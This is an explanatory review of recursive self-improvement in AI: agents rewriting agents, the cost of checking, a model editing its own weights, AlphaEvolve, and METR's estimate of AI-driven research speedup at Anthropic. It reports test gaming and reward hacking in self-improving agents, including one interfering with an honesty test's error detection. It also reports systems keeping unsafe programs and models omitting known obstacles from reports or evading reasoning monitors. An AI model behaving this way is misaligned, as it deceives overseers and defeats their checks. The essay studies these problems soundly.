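The final agent divides its effort among five styles of solution and switches style when progress stalls. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 7 to 50 times shorter in typical tasks on the four outside benchmarks. It matched or beat the production agent on these benchmarks, which played no part in choosing the rewrites. These results are better evidence than the grade, because picking the best of many noisy grades tends to favor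 lucky ones. But on two of the four, the version from step 47 did better than the final one.

In the main run, the production agent wrote all the rewrites and was never changed itself. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The run therefore shows that a human-designed agent can keep improving another agent, but not that the improved agent is better at improving agents.

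Srikanth and colleagues checked this separately in what they call an ignition test. They put the step-47 agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent. Both started from the same code and made three runs of 50 steps each. Final grades averaged 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The step-47 agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but three runs per agent were too few to tell whether this difference was real.

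The test was therefore inconclusive, and more runs would have been too expensive. It did show that an agent discovered by the loop could take over the job without an obvious loss of quality. This is the right experiment to repeat at a larger scale for the bootstrapping proposal, because it measures the link that a rising benchmark score does not measure.

### What checking costs

A rewrite is worthwhile only if it saves enough work, or brings enough extra success, to justify the effort of finding it. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured this effort by giving agents a stream of tasks and counting the tokens used to do the tasks and to improve the agents. Three of the methods they tested search for improvements and check them by running the agent again on earlier tasks. Meta-Harness rewrites the agent's control code, EvoSkill builds a collection of reusable skills, and RRSI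 limits changes that suit only one benchmark.

They compared these with a much simpler method. After every four tasks, a language model reads the recent failures and revises a single note of at most 2,048 tokens, which the agent sees during later tasks. The method doesn't test whether each revision helped. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 89 command-line tasks. The last column gives the share of each method's improvement cost spent on checking, across two models and two sets of tasks.

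| Method | Tasks solved | Total tokens | Improvement cost spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 69.7% | 186 million | None |
| Simple note | 78.7% | 215 million | None |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 763 million | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 899 million | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 606 million | 93.6% |

The note method solved one more task than Meta-Harness here, so the two were about equally accurate. Meta-Harness used 30 million fewer tokens than the note method on the tasks themselves, but it used 578 million to improve the agent. If it had then stopped changing the agent and kept saving tokens at the same rate, it would have needed about 1,600 more tasks to make up the difference.

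An expensive improvement could still recoup its cost for a company that runs an agent on millions of tasks. These streams were also short, and the researchers adapted some methods to a setting they weren't designed for. But the study identifies a difficulty for the whole self-application route, which is that a language model can propose a change in minutes, while testing whether it helps may take hundreds of runs. Unless testing also gets faster, models that propose better changes won't speed up the loop much.

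### Why gains may level off

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) gives a mathematical argument about when self-revision has to slow down. If the quality of an agent's work lies between 0 and 1, starts at 0.4 and improves every round, future gains can total at most 0.6. The gains must therefore shrink towards zero if the rounds continue forever.

In their account, the ceiling stays fixed as long as the agent can reach only a fixed set of changes. The agent can expand that set by adding to its scaffold. For example, it might write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, then reuse the script in later rounds to check repairs that it couldn't check before. The agent can then make progress on more problems with the same language model.

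They assume that a frozen model still sets a final ceiling, because there is a limit to how well it can use any scaffold. Raising that ceiling would require changing the model's weights or design. Running several copies and picking the best answer doesn't raise it either, because the group can do no better than its most capable member, although it may reach that level sooner.

The mathematics is simple, and the argument depends mostly on its assumptions. Gains on any score with a maximum must eventually shrink, even if the underlying ability keeps growing. Nobody has measured the set of changes that an agent can reach, or shown where a given model's ceiling lies. That ceiling may be too high to matter much in practice for many years.

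Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that gains shrank when agents revised their solutions to 55 software problems over four rounds. In 401 real programming sessions they also examined, the amount of changed code fell from one saved version to the next. But 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools showed the same pattern, so the decline may reflect how software projects usually develop. The team has proposed but not run a better experiment, which would keep the model fixed, add scaffold features one at a time, and measure both the gain per round and the number of tasks the agent can solve given many attempts.

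### A model that edits its own weights

In the November 2026 preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues went beyond the scaffold by giving an open Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights. The software in these sessions blocked the calculations needed for ordinary training, so the model had to choose every change by reasoning and writing code.

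At the start of a session, the model received its graded answers to practice maths problems. It could inspect its weights, change them with Python, and use up to 20 runs to test itself or examine its hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers compute. In a test, the original and edited versions answered the same problems with the same random settings. In the main set of sessions, the software also tested a proposed edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it.

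Many of the model's failures came from answers that never ended. In one example, it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. In an early session, the model compared its hidden states for finished and unfinished answers and found a direction u along which they differed. It then changed two weight matrices in layer 8 by the rule

new W = W − 0.05 × u uᵀ W

The edit removes 5% of what each matrix contributes along that direction. It raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 problems the model hadn't seen, with eight answers to each.

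The best later edit raised the score by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. It added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens. The gain is striking for such a simple change, but much of it probably comes from letting the model finish solutions it could already find. Comparing the edit with a rule that stops repetition while the model writes would show how much the edit itself adds.

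Fan and colleagues say that accuracy "only rises" over eight sessions. That is true of the version they would have deployed after each session, but the gains didn't build on one another because every session started from the original weights. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. The original model did all the editing, so an improved version could never improve itself further, and the experiment doesn't pass the test for recursion.

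The team also replaced a small block of weights in a copy of the model with random noise and asked the undamaged model to repair the copy. The table shows how models of four sizes did on both tasks.

| Model | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | Broke itself in tests, then withdrew its edits | 0% before and after |
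| 9 billion | 47.5% → 0% | 0% before and after |
| 27 billion | 57.2% → 63.8% at best | 0% → 33.0% |

The 27-billion-parameter model found the damage by comparing the largest weight in each matrix with the median. One matrix contained a weight 1,397 times the median, and the model reduced such extreme values. It also altered 19 healthy matrices. Changing only the faulty one would have brought the score to 55.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model on the same test. The model used only text problems to find the repair, but the repaired copy's accuracy on image tasks also rose, from 7.3% to 70.2%.

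The smaller models mostly tried random changes, and two of them submitted edits that had failed in their own tests. Here too, self-editing seems to need a fairly capable model to begin with, at least within this family. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication by 26 November, and larger models may behave differently.

### Gaming the score and keeping old mistakes

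An agent that edits its own code has more ways to cheat than one that only writes solutions. It may change how it reports results or disable a check that would have caught a mistake. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced at least one agent that scored well on a test of honesty by interfering with the test's error detection.

Self-improvement doesn't always make reward hacking worse. Srikanth and colleagues tested the AIDE² agents on writing fast code for graphics chips, a type of task the main run didn't include. They checked whether code that looked faster in a narrow test also helped in a real program. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for Weco's production agent. The test had only 38 cases, so the difference between the final agent and the production agent was about three cases.

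A genuine improvement can also become dangerous later. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models make programs more efficient while keeping them within a set of permissions. The team then changed the rules so that some shortcuts that had been safe became unsafe, and observed what the self-improving systems did.

In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept using an unsafe program because its old test score was still high, even though the archive contained a correct one. When the team retested the stored programs under the new rules, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed the original set of tests. Separate tests still found unsafe behaviour in three of the 48.

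Tests can also show that a program is unsafe without taking it out of use. Many systems keep the current program when every proposed replacement fails, even if the current program has failed too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend returning to an older version that passes the current tests, or pausing if there isn't one. In their main experiment, returning to a passing older version ended with fully correct programs whose running costs were on average more than 43% lower, not counting the tests. A system with a large archive would have to repeat such tests whenever its rules or surroundings change, and testing already uses most of the resources in several self-improvement methods.

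## AI systems that help build their successors

At the largest AI companies, coding agents now write training code, run experiments and analyse the results, and this work contributes to the next model. The self-editing agents mostly improved the scaffold around a frozen language model. An agent that helps train a new model can do more, because its work affects the successor's weights.

AI's contribution to building its successors can be measured by the share of code it writes, the speed of research, or the speed at which models become more capable. People often confuse these measures, which can differ a lot. AI might write 90% of a team's code while the team completes 1.5 times as many experiments and its models improve only 1.2 times as fast. The bootstrapping proposal depends on a large increase in the speed of model improvement, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

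### From more code to faster research

Alphabet said in 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Such a share is a poor measure of productivity. If AI adds nine throwaway lines to every line a person writes, it writes 90% of the code, but the person gets no more done than before. According to a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it so easy to produce code of very low value.

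In a July 2026 note for METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Thomas Kwa asks how much more research value a researcher creates by producing eight times as much code. The answer depends on how important code is compared with researchers' other work. Some of the extra code may add nothing, for example if people write it because programming with AI is fun.

Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours of a 100-hour project on coding and the other 60 on reading, planning, waiting for experiments and discussing results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 65 hours and the researcher finishes about 1.5 times as many projects. If the researcher's total code output has grown eightfold, each project contains about five times as much code as before. Even instant coding would make this researcher only about 1.7 times as fast.

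Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a stricter measure of research speed, "serial labor acceleration". An acceleration of 4 means that AI is worth as much to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, without tiring. That work includes meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain in productivity from its model Mythos, but the post considers it very unlikely that this amounted to a serial labor acceleration of 4.

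Faster research doesn't guarantee faster growth in capability. Researchers may have to wait for chips, or the remaining ideas may be harder to find. It is also difficult to tell how much AI-written code contributes to capability, because a stronger model writes more code whatever made it stronger. If the improvement came from a larger training run, for example, code output and capability could rise together even if the extra code contributed little.

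### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, an automatic programmer that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improved some of the tools used to build its own successor. Engineers mark the part of a program they want to improve and write a function that scores any version of the program. Gemini language models propose edits, and the system runs and scores each edited program. A database keeps good and varied versions for the models to build on.

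Google DeepMind reported these gains in Google's own systems:

| Where | What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | The rule that assigns jobs to machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average |
| Gemini's training | How a routine splits large matrix multiplications into smaller ones | The routine runs 23% faster, and training takes 1% less time |
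| Attention, a central operation in language models | Low-level instructions for graphics chips | Up to 32.5% faster |
| A future TPU | An arithmetic circuit, by removing unnecessary bits | Google's engineers adopted the change |

A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. Since this shortened the whole training run by only 1%, the routine must have taken up about 5% of it. Google would need about 69 successive 1% reductions to halve the training time. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said the feedback loop took months.

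AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and has shortened Gemini's training, which creates a feedback loop. But a shorter training run mainly produces the same model sooner and more cheaply. The successor becomes more capable only if Google uses the savings for more training or experiments.

These tasks are also unusually easy to check. A computer can time a routine in seconds, test a scheduling rule on records of past workloads, and verify that a simplified circuit still gives the right results. A new training method has no such quick test. AlphaEvolve is therefore strong evidence that AI can automate the parts of AI development that a machine can score quickly, and weaker evidence that it can automate the rest.

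### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic publishes a figure for research work as well as code. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale of automation levels from the research group Epoch AI. At level 3, AI collaborates with people, and at level 4 it leads a task from start to finish under supervision. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, when more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4.

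According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, with a person still supervising. If the 26% that Claude leads took people no time and everything else took as long as before, people would finish about 1.35 times as much work. Any larger gain would have to come from tasks that people and Claude do together, and the index doesn't measure how much faster those go.

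OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028. ABC News also reports that Elon Musk said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's Grok models.

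The companies don't agree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some include any feedback from AI into the next model, while others mean only a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the weaker kind has been going on for years, with people using one generation of models to help write the code for the next. He thought attempts to have models train and improve new systems had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the companies are now much closer to such leaps.

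The highest figures come from asking employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

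In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for relying on a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and that the report as a whole didn't adequately support its conclusion.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its findings, published on 5 November, are the best public evidence on this question because they come from outsiders who saw far more than the company publishes.

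The AI commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on the efficiency of its algorithms, figures for training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

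METR concludes that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published measurement supporting this is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, so scores can keep rising after models reach full marks on the easier benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

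Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models the public can't use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Zvi points out that results from the public models alone would also fit a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. A single jump would speed up progress only temporarily. If a score normally rises 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 10, progress appears to double that year, then returns to its usual rate. The newer scores make a single jump a less likely explanation, although they cover only a few months.

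Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's speed has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times its old level. AI would then be making Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The interviews and surveys are consistent with a doubling caused by AI, but METR considers employees' own reports of a 12-fold speedup very weak evidence. Employees gave these estimates with little thought in informal polls, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

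METR also read the public version and a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and compared its findings with them. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. METR takes no payment for such work, though companies it has worked with have given it access to their models.

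### The missing evidence

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to say whether the conclusions depended on the removed evidence, and they did. Infobae reports that METR admits the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret the data.

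Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is a serious safety concern, but most of the evidence for the estimate's weakest step, the attribution to AI, remains unpublished. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

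### Other explanations

METR gives two reasons its index could exaggerate the acceleration. First, the index measures tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and models may have improved less at other tasks. This is plausible because developers can use a checker to train models directly on verifiable tasks. Second, the baseline is the growth rate between 2023 and 2025, which may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 1.3 times the baseline, a present rate of twice the baseline is only about 1.5 times normal.

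New training methods can also speed up AI progress, whether people or AI systems invent them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People developed the first reasoning models before AI did much of the research, so acceleration alone doesn't show that AI is improving AI.

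Industry-wide figures can also mislead. Todd shows in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose. METR's comparison avoids this problem because it covers a single company.

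Research compute could also account for some of the speed-up. METR's published statement rules out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also need chips for small experiments and for running the AI agents that assist them. If Anthropic gave its researchers far more chips for this work, it could have moved faster even without much better assistants.

### A model of labour and compute

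A simple formula, with exponents picked only for illustration, makes the speed of progress depend on both inputs:

speed of progress = constant × labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour means the total research effort of people and AI, measured in human terms. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of progress. Doubling only one raises the speed by less than 50%. Quadrupling the labour on the same chips multiplies the speed by 4^0.55, or about 2.1.

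| Research labour | Research compute | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Unchanged | 2.1 times |
| 12 times | Unchanged | 3.9 times |
| Unchanged | 4 times | 1.9 times |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 2.0 times |

In the last row, AI increases labour by only 50%, yet progress doubles, and most of the gain comes from chips. Someone who sees only the doubling can't distinguish this case from the first row.

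In his July note, Kwa guessed that Anthropic's overall research would reach twice its normal speed when its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. The exponents above fit this guess, since 3.5^0.55 is 1.99. Kwa also used the distinction between labour and compute to explain how each researcher could be more than twice as productive even if, as Anthropic had said, Mythos sped up overall research progress by well under a factor of two.

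With these exponents, the 12-fold self-reports don't fit METR's estimate well. With compute unchanged, 12 times the labour would make progress almost four times as fast, which is above METR's range. If AI makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, the formula implies only about 2.5 times the labour. Employees may greatly overestimate their gains, most of the extra work may do little to improve models, or the formula may give labour too much weight.

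The formula probably also greatly underestimates how much a shortage of compute would eventually hold researchers back. It implies that a hundred times the labour would give more than 12 times the progress on the same chips, but researchers can't learn much from ideas they have no chips to test. Another weakness is that AI can save compute, for example by finding a bug before an experiment starts, and that saving could be counted as either extra compute or extra labour.

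A rise in research compute doesn't by itself explain Anthropic's doubling, because the company presumably also added chips during the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. Research compute would have to have grown considerably faster after October 2025, or the new chips would have to have been more useful. METR saw detailed compute figures that could help show whether either happened, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell.

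### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

Good's intelligence explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, so a company that doubles its speed once and then continues at that speed would not produce one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, written by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham for METR in July 2026, discusses a paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research. The paper examines whether feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

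A small extension of the labour and compute formula shows what such feedback requires. One step here means the amount of progress that Anthropic used to make in a year. If each step improves AI enough to double the total research labour while compute stays the same, each step makes researchers 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. But researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so the next step takes more work.

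If the next step needs 30% more work, progress is about 13% faster than before (1.46 / 1.3 = 1.13). If this repeats, each step takes less time than the last. If the first step takes a year, infinitely many steps would fit into about nine years, so some limit would have to stop the process before then. If each step instead needs 60% more work than the last, progress slows by about 8% every time, even though AI keeps getting better at research.

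How much AI systems can speed up the development of their successors depends on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much AI labour can do without more chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says experts disagree wildly about the result. Some expect better software alone to produce several years of AI progress in one year, while others expect harder ideas or a shortage of compute to prevent this. A company could learn more by giving several research teams the same AI assistants but different amounts of compute, then comparing how much each team achieves.

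METR saw no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more. It also sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

Forecasts based on the automation index are less secure. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude could be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. But a share that has risen from 1% to 26% must grow more slowly before it reaches 100%, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. METR's doubling is limited in a different way, because it compares Anthropic with its own past. The test for recursion would be to give the old and new models to equal research teams and see which team builds the better successor.

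### Self-improvement thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have both set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic warned in an amended S-1 that its evaluations and forecasts of future models suggested that it would soon reach the threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. An S-1 is the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report, dates Anthropic's filing to 2 November 2026.

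UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* adds that Anthropic hadn't identified any current model as having crossed the threshold but was still evaluating the data. The company also admitted that it had failed to notice some past accelerations before they happened and might miss others. Companies have good legal reasons to list every risk in such a filing, so the warning alone doesn't show how close the threshold is. The admission is more informative because it concerns something that had already happened.

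Three days later METR published its findings. Ajeya Cotra of METR drew a stronger conclusion, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, based on her colleagues' report and the company's policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. A threshold for acceleration caused by AI is hard to apply when even METR, with its access to internal data, can only tentatively estimate how much acceleration AI has caused.

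In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), a safety report on two new models, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, according to passages quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released outside the company. The other model, GPT-6.2 Sol, falls below the High threshold.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework defined "High" as help equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. Full automation of AI research belonged to the next level, "Critical". By that definition, a "High" rating concerns the speed of research. It doesn't mean that the model can improve itself without people, or establish that OpenAI's models are improving any faster.

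### Where people still decide

People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and much less by working fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. AlphaEvolve also relies on engineers, who choose the problem and write the scoring function before the search begins.

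People also decide how far to extend that autonomy. Anthropic stated in its filing that it doesn't expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build future frontier models entirely on its own, without substantial human oversight or understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. The company is considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in control. OpenAI says rapid recursive self-improvement isn't necessarily an outcome to pursue.

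Outsiders now have somewhat more opportunity to examine these decisions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under a separate arrangement from October, six METR employees have similar access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question.

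People who direct research through AI agents also depend on the agents' reports. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A researcher who relies on such a report may choose the next experiment without knowing that the last one went wrong.
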